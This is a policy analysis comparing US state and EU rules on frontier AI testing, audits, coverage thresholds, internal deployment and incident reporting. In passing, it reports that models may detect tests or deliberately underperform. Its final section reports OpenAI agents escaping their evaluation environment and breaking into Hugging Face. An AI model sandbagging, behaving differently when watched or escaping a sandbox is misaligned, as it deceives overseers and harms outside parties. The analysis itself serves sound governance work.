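Companies often revise a system card after publishing it. On 9 September, six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. It also removed a chart that it thought might confuse readers. On 22 September it corrected scores from health tests that it had run with the wrong configuration.

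Anthropic edited its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 several times in February. One edit changed a commitment about "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to one about "all future frontier models". Anthropic said this matched the wording of its original promise. The added word narrows the promise, and readers can see the change only because Anthropic listed it in a changelog. Anthropic also added a changelog to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it, mostly to list corrections of small errors.

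SB 53 does not require a changelog for a transparency report, or any update while the model stays the same. Its ban on misleading statements gives companies some reason to correct mistakes, because a company that discovered a wrong score and left it online would have a weaker good-faith defence. The law does not require companies to report new evidence that makes an accurate old card out of date.

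A company can miss a legal deadline even when it publishes more than it has to. Anthropic released its Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, after the system card was public, and then added links to the report in the card. If the card had not summarised the assessments required by SB 53, the later report could not have corrected the omission, because the summaries are due by the day of deployment.

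The Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to update the Model Reports of their most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed or the company will release a more capable one within a month. The company must give the AI Office each update, with a changelog, within five business days of confirming it. A serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one can also require an update. In California, a company may have to report an incident to OES, but it can leave the model's system card unchanged.

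## Who tests the models and who checks the developer's claims

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but allows them to report that none did.

A law can require a company to test its models, require the tests to be good, or require someone outside the company to check the company's claims. The four regimes combine these duties differently.

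| Regime | Must the developer test? | Must the test be good? | Must an outsider confirm anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only as far as its own framework commits it | No standard | No |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, but the framework must go into detail | No standard | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | No standard | Yes, from 2028: whether the developer followed its framework and the act's disclosure rules |
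| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, at the state of the art | Usually: outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions |

### Whether a test has to take place

SB 53 does not itself require developers to test their models, so what a developer has to test depends on its framework. Suppose the company in the biology example writes in its framework that it will ask three senior scientists whether each new model has crossed the threshold. Asking them is enough to comply, but if the company had promised a laboratory trial before every release, it would break the law by skipping one.

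The rule on internal use is similar. A developer must send OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company, so a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to send. It would still have to explain in its framework how it assesses that risk, and most explanations would be hard to reconcile with sending no summaries for a long time.

New York comes a little closer to mandating tests, because its rule requires more detail in the framework. A company that names its tests to comply has also promised to run them.

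In the EU, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must test them regardless of what they write in their frameworks. Article 55 of the AI Act requires them to evaluate the models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. These duties apply to Meta, which did not sign the Code, as well as to the companies that did.

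### What makes a test good enough

A test may show little about what a model can do if the model refuses to answer. Suppose a company asks its model 50 questions about a dangerous pathogen. It has trained the model to refuse such requests, so the model declines most of them, and staff record a low score and conclude that the model is below the capability threshold. An attacker who spent a few days getting around the refusals might find that the model is much more capable than the score suggested.

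If the company promised only "a test", it has kept its promise under all three state laws. The Attorney General's best argument would be that the company misled the public by announcing that the model was below the threshold. The company has a defence if its statement was honest and reasonable, but experts could testify that no competent tester would have relied on those refusals. The ban on false statements therefore sets a weak minimum standard for tests, but only when the company makes a claim based on them.

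The Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to evaluate models with scientific rigour. This includes ensuring that a test measures what its designers meant it to measure, that its results hold outside the test, and that other people can reproduce them. Signatories must also make a serious effort to bring out everything the model can do, at least matching the effort of the attackers they are worried about, and must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Evaluators need relevant expertise and enough time, computing power and access to the model.

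The 50 questions would not meet this standard. To meet it, the company would have to get past the refusals, give the model the tools an attacker might, and repeat the test. OpenAI partly addressed the same problem in the GPT-6 Astra card by recalculating biology scores with refusals counted as successes.

A signatory can meet the Code's "state of the art" standard with a poor test if no better test of that risk is available, and the Code sets no pass marks. The AI Office has to decide whether the company did what a capable evaluator would have done. That is still a technical question, but it is more manageable than deciding whether the model is safe.

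### Outside evaluators in the EU

For each systemic risk, a signatory of the Code must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model in addition to its own staff. Outside evaluation isn't required if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. It also isn't required if the signatory started looking for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone qualified. In that case, the signatory must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

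The exception for companies that search for an evaluator and fail to find one is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but the company runs the search and sets the terms. A specialist who wants a month with the model may turn down an offer of three days. The AI Office would probably need to see the company's correspondence with evaluators to tell whether the search failed because of a shortage or because of the terms offered.

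Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. None of the three state laws gives officials an equivalent power to test a model. State officials can read what the company sends them and investigate suspected violations.

In the EU, then, outsiders mainly examine the model. Illinois has chosen to have an outsider examine the company.

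### The Illinois audit

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move away from relying only on developers' own documents and self-reported compliance. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act also included a third-party audit, but negotiators left it out of the final law.

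The developer picks and pays its own auditor. The Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. The state doesn't license or approve auditors, and a developer can use the same one every year.

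The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the act. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are understandable for a document that describes how to steal model weights, but if they applied to every document, the auditor would find it hard to check one against another.

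The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the act, which contains the duty to follow the framework, the rules on revising it, the requirements for transparency reports and internal-use summaries, and the ban on false statements. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the whistleblower protections are in other sections, so the audit doesn't cover them.

Mondaq's briefing says that auditors will examine "model risks and mitigations", which is more than the text requires. In the biology example, an auditor would check that staff ran the promised test, the right committee saw the result and the filters were working before release. The auditor would not have to repeat the test or ask whether the threshold was too high.

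The ban on false statements may lead auditors further into questions of safety. If the company has said publicly that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, an auditor checking compliance with the ban has to look at the evidence for that claim. The act allows a cautious auditor to confirm only that a test report exists, and a more demanding one to ask whether the test supports the claim.

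Another provision suggests that legislators had a broader audit in mind than the one section 10 requires. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if, among other conditions, the federal law requires independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting".

The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied". If there were material deviations, it must describe them, give the reasons for them and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. That assessment could be the most useful part, because outsiders otherwise know little about who can stop a release. The report must also explain the auditor's method, list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest,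 and the lead auditor must sign it.

The developer must keep the full, unredacted report until five years after the model's deployment ends, and is the only party certain to have it in the long run. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

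National Law Review says that the state receives full audit reports, but the act entitles officials who request one only to a version "with redactions". The act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one, perhaps in an investigation. Ordinarily, the audited company decides which parts of the findings the Attorney General sees, within the act's general limits on redactions.

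The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 at the earliest. The act requires the developer to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the report. The duty to have a framework starts in Illinois on the same day, so an auditor working in January 2028 would have almost no conduct to examine. The first informative report may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

Illinois also requires large developers to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would help someone compare many releases, but it would not make a summary that omits the scores easier to verify.

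### California's two auditor laws

Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 in September 2026. Both concern outside auditors, and neither requires a frontier developer to hire one.

California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit covers the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has put in place for an AI system and needs in order to comply with state law.

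To register, an auditor gives the agency its contact details, qualifications, procedures and the standards it applies. It does not have to pass an exam, and the state must say prominently that registration is not an endorsement. The agency can investigate a complaint and remove an auditor that breaks the rules.

The independence rules are more detailed than Illinois's. An auditor may not examine its own work, or take on a client if an interest or relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the matter under audit. Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while working on the audit. Legislators dropped a provision from an earlier version of the bill that would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Licensed accountants count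 as meeting the independence rules if they follow their profession's standards.

Under AB 1405, an auditor's report must include the results and the evidence for them, and state whether the client followed its own internal safety standards, where these are within the scope of the audit. It must also describe any material gaps in the access or information the auditor received. Illinois has no rule as explicit on gaps. If a developer let the auditor read a vital document for only an hour, the auditor should record that in the report, although AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the client.

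The definition of a covered audit creates a problem for organisations that test models, because it may include some of their work. Apollo Research examined Astra's behaviour, which is not an internal control. But a developer that promises filters in its framework needs them in order to comply with SB 53, so an outside laboratory that tests those filters might arguably be conducting a covered audit. The agency can adopt regulations and should settle this before 2029.

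SB 813 deals more directly with whether a model is dangerous. It lets the state designate auditors as "independent verification organizations" if they have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the designation criteria, and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The agency must at least consider an applicant's methods, technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The act sets no date for the first designation.

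The July 2026 version of the bill would have created a state commission, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The commission would have published minimum standards, based on existing legal requirements, and advanced standards for developers that substantially exceeded them. The enacted law has no commission and does not divide standards into minimum and advanced.

The law's framework is voluntary. The act states that it doesn't require any developer to hire a designated organisation or undergo an audit, or make anyone liable solely for failing to meet a standard. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also describes the framework as voluntary, but says less accurately that the law establishes "independent, third-party evaluations". In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the law's standards is relevant evidence but not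 conclusive, which gives developers some reason to pay for one.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| What the outsider examines | Compliance with the framework and the act's disclosure rules | Controls and processes needed to comply with state law | The risks of an AI system or model |
| State control over the outsider | No approval in advance | Registration, and removal for violations | Designation, which the state can suspend or end |
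| Main date | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |

California has therefore begun to regulate auditors before requiring large frontier developers to use them. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws are a first step towards audit requirements and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If she is right that requirements will follow, the order makes sense, because a later law could refer to auditors already on the state's registry. However, under the enacted dates, California's registry will open a year after the Illinois audits begin.

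### The checks that already take place

None of these state audit duties had begun by December 2026. The only outside checks so far have been tests of models, which developers arrange with government institutes and private evaluators. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.3-Codex, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra. No state law requires these tests, but in the EU they can help a signatory meet the Code's rule on outside evaluators.

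A government institute has a clear advantage over a paid auditor because the developer doesn't pay it, but it still depends on the developer for access. Limited access left some of the outside work on Astra incomplete or inconclusive, and OpenAI released the model without waiting for longer tests. An outside evaluator that can't delay a release can only report what it managed to do in the time available.

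In an essay published on 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to closer scrutiny by embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, companies including Anthropic and OpenAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for outside auditors, among other measures.

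An evaluator who works inside a company could see things that a three-day test misses, such as how staff use a model before release or how managers respond to an unwelcome result. This would help most in assessing how companies use models internally. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share their assumptions, and the company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes.

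Both companies made the pledge after publishing their early September system cards, so the outside work in those cards shows only what evaluators could do under the older arrangements. The pledge should count as a check once named evaluators have worked inside each company and can report what they saw and what they were not allowed to see. As with other voluntary promises, California can enforce either company's pledge under SB 53 only if that company writes it into its statutory framework.

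### How much the tests can prove

Laws that refer to capability thresholds depend on someone being able to tell when a model has crossed one, and this is getting harder for the most capable models. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model succeeds at half the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do the same work. In January 2026 it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes.

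By May, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model solves nearly every task in a set, the results show that its limit is beyond those tasks but not how far beyond. The method also adds uncertainty. In March, METR fixed a problem in its modelling, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

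If a company promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, neither the company nor the Attorney General could use METR's current tasks to show whether a model had reached that point. A ten-hour threshold would be easier to enforce because the tasks can still measure performance at that level. A company that wants its promise to be enforceable in court should therefore set the threshold within the range of an existing test, or say what it will do when models exceed that range.

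Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use, so their good behaviour is weaker evidence that they are safe. This was one reason Apollo's results for Astra were inconclusive. The problem is most serious for tests of how a model tends to behave. It also affects tests of ability if a model deliberately underperforms, which is why the Code tells signatories to guard against this.

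Both problems make a reassuring result less reliable than an alarming one. A model that completes a dangerous task in a well-run test can do that task, but a model that fails may still have the ability if the testers didn't find how to elicit it. Good laws and frameworks would therefore let a single success trigger safeguards but require more than one failure before a company could do without them. OpenAI came close to this rule in its precautionary treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber capability.

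### Whether audits should be compulsory

Supporters of audits often compare them with financial auditing. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition told California legislators that businesses "would not work without audited financial statements", according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings. A developer knows far more about its models than outsiders do, and it benefits from sounding careful. If nobody checks, outsiders can't tell whether a company ran the tests it promised.

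At the same hearing, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature". She said the field lacked objective standards and a professional framework for judging auditors, and that a registry without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust". The comparison with financial auditing partly supports her. Accountants check a company's books against detailed rules that took decades to develop, and there are no similar rules for deciding whether an AI model is safe enough.

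Her objection is strong against an audit of safety but much weaker against an audit of compliance. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to find out whether a company ran the test it promised, or whether its safety committee met before the release. Ordinary methods such as reading records and interviewing staff are enough for much of that. Illinois has mostly limited its audit to questions of this kind, so its vague reference to "generally accepted auditing standards" does less harm than it would in an audit of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 despite the audit requirement, so at least one company likely to be audited evidently finds the audits acceptable.

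The shortage of auditors is a more practical difficulty. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculated in May 2026 that the later start date gave the field about a year and a half to build expertise. That is short for a new profession, but only a handful of companies now qualify as large frontier developers, so Illinois needs only a few competent teams. A legal duty also gives firms a reason to hire and train people. Few people will specialise in audits that nobody has to buy, so delaying the requirement until enough auditors exist could mean delaying it indefinitely.

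Independence is the hardest problem. Auditors have so few clients that losing one may mean losing a large share of their business, and the developer decides whether to hire them again. Illinois bans payment that depends on the result, but the hope of being rehired could influence an auditor in much the same way. Stricter independence rules would reduce this pressure but worsen the shortage of auditors, because many people with the right expertise have worked for a developer or advised one. SaferAI, for example, helped to write G42's framework. If G42 needed a covered audit in California, the rule against auditing one's own work should prevent SaferAI from conducting it. An organisation that had carried out risk assessments for a developer could also be barred from auditing it. Illinois might allow both organisations to conduct the audits, since its rule on conflicts concerns financial interests.

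Cost matters more to the state and smaller auditors than to the developers. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The enacted law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If 100 auditors split the lower figure equally, each would pay $50,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could easily afford but a small research group might not.

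On balance, Illinois was right to require compliance audits. They address a weakness of the California model, where officials have few ways to discover that a company has ignored its own framework, and they don't depend on the least reliable tests. The main danger is that people will take a clean report as evidence that the models are safe, even though a company that follows a weak framework will pass. It would reduce that danger, at almost no cost, if each published summary stated prominently that the auditor had not assessed the models' safety.

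Illinois could deal with much of the independence problem without waiting for more auditors. It could require the auditor to send the full report directly to the Attorney General, who would see the findings before the developer redacted anything. Once there are enough qualified firms, legislators could also let the state choose the auditor from a short list, or require a developer to change auditors every few years.

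## Which developers, models and stages of development are covered

Only a few companies will need an Illinois audit, because all three states reserve their heaviest duties for developers that exceed thresholds for both computing power and revenue. The EU uses only a computing power threshold, set ten times lower, so its rules reach some developers that the states do not cover.

### How the laws count computing power

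California defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). New York and Illinois use the same figure. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give 10^23 operations as a guide figure for whether a model counts as general-purpose.

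All three states count the compute used in the original training run and in later training, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning. Engineers often estimate training compute as six times the number of weights in the model times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the states' threshold. If the company uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model counts as a frontier model.

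The rules are less clear for a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. Suppose a software firm downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and adds 10^23 of its own. The result seems to fit the definition of a frontier model, because the original training run counts. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, which suggests that the firm's own training has to pass 10^26 operations. The Illinois General Assembly left those words out, so the firm is slightly more likely to be covered there.

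Under EU rules, a company that modifies another's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 operations, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. This fallback is much stricter for the largest models. For the model in the example, a firm that knows the figure could use almost 7 × 10^25 operations before becoming a provider, about 20 times the fallback threshold.

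A modifier that becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model must meet all the systemic-risk obligations, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later changes are always part of the same model's life cycle, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

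### Why computing power is a weak guide

Outsiders can rarely check whether a model exceeds the training-compute threshold. SB 53 doesn't require transparency reports to include training compute. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can count them, but the amount of training data usually remains private. For a closed model, outsiders often know neither number.

Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators need to know a model's training compute to show that a law covers it, but often can't demand the figure until they have shown that it does. New York and Illinois partly solve this by requiring large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, and both states will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The lists will show which companies consider themselves covered, but a company that wrongly left itself off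 would still be hard to find. California has no such register.

Computing power is also becoming a less reliable sign of danger, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Suppose the amount needed to train a model with some dangerous skill halves every year. If it takes 2 × 10^26 operations today, it would take 5 × 10^25 in two years. The state laws would then no longer cover such a model, although it would be just as dangerous and cheaper to build.

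Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, weakens the threshold further. The small model acquires much of the large one's skill with a fraction of the computing power. SB 53 counts the computing power used to train the small model but doesn't mention what was used to train the large one. A developer can also let a model work longer on each answer, which often improves the results without adding to the training total.

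Lawmakers chose computing power largely because a company can estimate it before training starts, when it can't yet know what the model will be able to do. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, but considers a compute threshold the most suitable approach for now. The Commission can also use criteria in the AI Act to designate a model below 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, a power state officials don't have.

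California's legislators expected the threshold to become outdated. They wrote in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. The department can't change the definitions itself, so the threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature changes it.

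### The revenue line

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. The revenue of an investor with a minority stake and no control doesn't count.

The laws' heavier duties depend on a developer's sales, regardless of its funding. New York's original bill instead covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power, according to MultiState. It would have applied to a well-funded start-up with no customers. The final act uses a sales test like California's, so such a start-up has only the lighter duties.

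The danger from a model doesn't depend on how well it sells, although a revenue test protects small businesses. A company that has spent $300 million on training can afford to write a safety framework, even if its revenue is low.

### Three hypothetical developers

The first of these invented companies is a US laboratory with $20 billion in revenue, a model that took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, and customers in all three states and the EU. The start-up has raised $3 billion and earns $40 million a year. Its model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and is sold in the same places. The foreign company earns $2 billion and publishes the weights of a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train.

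| Regime | US laboratory | Start-up | Foreign open-weight company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework, full transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | Basic transparency reports, incident reports | None |
| New York, from 2027 | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | As in California | None |
| Illinois | As in New York, with the framework due from 2028, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | As in California | None |
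| EU | All systemic-risk duties | All systemic-risk duties, with less detail in some documents under the Code | All systemic-risk duties |

State and EU rules differ most for the start-up. The three state acts require little of it beyond the short reports in the table, though California and Illinois also require it to protect employees who report serious dangers. The acts' penalty sections apply only to large developers, so the start-up can't be fined under them for publishing nothing. In the EU, it has to test the same model using state-of-the-art methods and manage its systemic risks.

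If the start-up earned $600 million in 2027, it would become a large developer on 1 January 2028 and would need a framework that day, since California allows no transition period. If a company with more than $500 million in revenue bought the start-up, it would probably become a large developer immediately, because the buyer's revenue from the previous year would count.

The foreign company has no obligations under the state laws because its model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act does cover the model, and publishing the weights doesn't reduce the company's obligations, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models exclude those with systemic risk.

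If its next model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the foreign company would be a large frontier developer. Publishing the weights would count as deployment under SB 53, because it lets other people copy and modify the model. SB 53 isn't limited to companies based in California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but a model that New Yorkers can download would probably qualify. The company would then have to explain in its framework how it limits catastrophic risk from a model whose users can remove the safeguards.

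### One model from training to release

The table follows the US laboratory's next model, assuming that New York's act and all of Illinois's duties are in force and that the laboratory has signed the EU Code.

| Stage | State laws | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Security for unreleased weights, as the framework describes; disclosure statements already on file in New York and Illinois | Notice to the Commission; risk assessment during development |
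| Testing | The tests that the framework promises | State-of-the-art tests, usually with outside evaluators |
| Internal use | Review before extensive use; regular summaries of any risk assessments | Unsettled if the company never releases the model |
| Limited release | Transparency report, if customers receive the model for their own use | Model Report, if the release places the model on the market |
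| General release | No new report unless the model has changed substantially | Updates to the Model Report when the case for accepting the risk weakens |

Some duties begin before a model exists. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will.

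State laws are less clear about whether they cover a model while it is being trained. They define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company could argue that a half-trained model doesn't yet count. OpenAI has proposed covering models in training.

Developers don't have to publish a report when they give outsiders access to a model for evaluation, because that isn't deployment. Illinois also exempts access for research, so a developer could probably give a university there access to an unreleased model without publishing one.

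### Internal use under the state laws

A company may use a model internally for months before anyone outside knows about it. Kwon and Casper give several reasons to worry about this period. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do. And when a company uses its best model to build the next one, the decisions it makes in private affect the models it later sells.

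A January 2026 analysis compared the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. It found the same three gaps in all four. It is often unclear whether the rules cover internal use, assessments happen at set points although internal models change continually, and regulators know little beyond what companies tell them. The analysis traces these gaps to product regulation, which assumes that a company finishes a product before selling it and that the danger comes from customers using it. The federal bill, for example, defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment couldn't stop internal use.

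Two of the ten framework topics in the state laws directly concern internal use: managing catastrophic risk from it, and reviewing assessments and safeguards before a company uses a model "extensively internally". The laws don't define extensive use, which Kwon and Casper call a critical ambiguity because it is unclear when development becomes regulated use.

The wording is ambiguous, but this matters less than they suggest, because "extensively" qualifies only the review. Suppose the laboratory gives its new model to 30 engineers in March and to all 3,000 staff in May. It could say that use became extensive only in May and hold its review then. But the framework's section on internal risk must still cover the engineers' use in March, and if the laboratory assesses that risk, it must send the state a summary.

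California requires these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to OES in writing. In New York and Illinois, the state must agree to any other schedule. None of the three laws requires the developer to send the test data behind a summary, so officials can't easily tell whether the summary is accurate. The ban on misleading statements still covers the summaries, because it isn't limited to public statements. The Illinois audit requirement, which legislators enacted after Kwon and Casper's analysis, should at least establish whether a company sent its summaries.

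Few people will read the summaries, because OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. SB 53 allows OES to pass incident reports and employees' reports to other parts of government, but it doesn't mention the summaries. The Attorney General, who alone can sue for the act's civil penalties, therefore has no clear right to see them. New York's law is better on this point, because its office may share the summaries and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General.

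Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal where developers submit the summaries, but in May 2026 it didn't give the number received or describe their contents. The yearly report that Cal OES must produce from January 2027 need only cover critical safety incidents. New York's equivalent, from 2028, can include anything its office considers relevant to frontier model safety, so it could cover general findings from the summaries. Cal OES could at least show whether developers are sending summaries by publishing how many it receives, and from how many companies, without revealing anything sensitive.

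### Whether the AI Act reaches a model that stays inside the company

The AI Act covers a model that a company has released in the EU, even when staff also use it internally. People disagree about whether the Act covers models that a company hasn't released and may never release.

Kwon and Casper, drawing on a 2025 analysis by Matteo Pistillo, argue that the Act usually covers these models too. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service, including those it supplies "for own use". For general-purpose models, the relevant provision refers only to placing them on the market. But recital 97, in the Act's preamble, says that a company that builds its model into a system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. To use a model for daily work, a laboratory almost always has to connect it to tools and data, which makes it part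 of a system.

They also think the Act's research exemption is too narrow to help the company. It covers systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and a model that speeds up the development of commercial products also has a commercial purpose.

A company could reply that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. A model that helps to write its successor arguably fits that description. Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The recital adds that systemic-risk models should always remain subject to the relevant duties, which supports Kwon and Casper. However, a recital can only guide how the Act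 is interpreted and can't create a duty that the articles leave out.

Kwon and Casper's reading is more convincing for a model that does daily work across a company than for one that a research team is still trying out. A company would also have a stronger defence if only staff outside the EU could use the model, because the argument depends on a system being put into service in the EU. The Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

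Even if the Act applies, the AI Office may learn little about the model. Kwon and Casper expect the Office to receive mainly the company's framework, because the Code requires a Model Report only when a company places a model on the market. That expectation fits poorly with their reading of recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing the model on the market, the company should owe a Model Report before that use begins.

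### Internal models that keep changing

Quarterly summaries are poorly suited to models that change daily. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses an internal model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be far more capable, but the company can treat each change as too small to require disclosure.

The text of the EU Code handles this better, because new tools or more computing power for running the model can require the company to update its Model Report. But the company judges whether the changes have materially undermined its earlier reasoning, and it could still consider them one at a time. A framework could prevent this by requiring the company to assess together all changes made since the last full assessment.

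Kwon and Casper suggest making duties depend on what an internal model does, such as performing work the company relies on, having access to sensitive infrastructure or running with fewer safeguards. Those tests are closely related to the danger, but regulators would have to trust the company's description. A threshold for the total computing power used to run the model would be easier to verify, though it might cover a harmless model that handles routine work and miss a dangerous one that runs rarely.

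They also propose that companies send evaluation data and methods along with their summaries. California could adopt this fairly easily, since OES already has a confidential portal and rules on who may read submissions. It would be harder to hire people who can tell from the data whether a company's conclusion is sound.

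## Incident reporting and the Hugging Face breach

Developers send California summaries of internal risk on a schedule, but they must report certain dangerous events within days. That duty had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Press reports said that California's law did not require OpenAI to report the breach, but the law's wording makes that less certain.

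### Deadlines and recipients

| Regime | Event | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after the developer discovers it | OES |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that it occurred | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
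| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Without undue delay; for signatories of the Code, 2 to 15 days | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, California and New York shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority. In New York, the developer must also report to the state's office within 72 hours, according to Mondaq. California's SB 53 is less clear on whether a developer that has alerted the police must also report to OES.

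New York's deadline also gives a company less room to delay. The 72 hours start once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so postponing a formal conclusion does not extend the deadline. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, but SB 53 does not specify whose knowledge counts. If an engineer notices something in May that the managers responsible for reporting only understand in July, it is unclear which month the 15 days start in.

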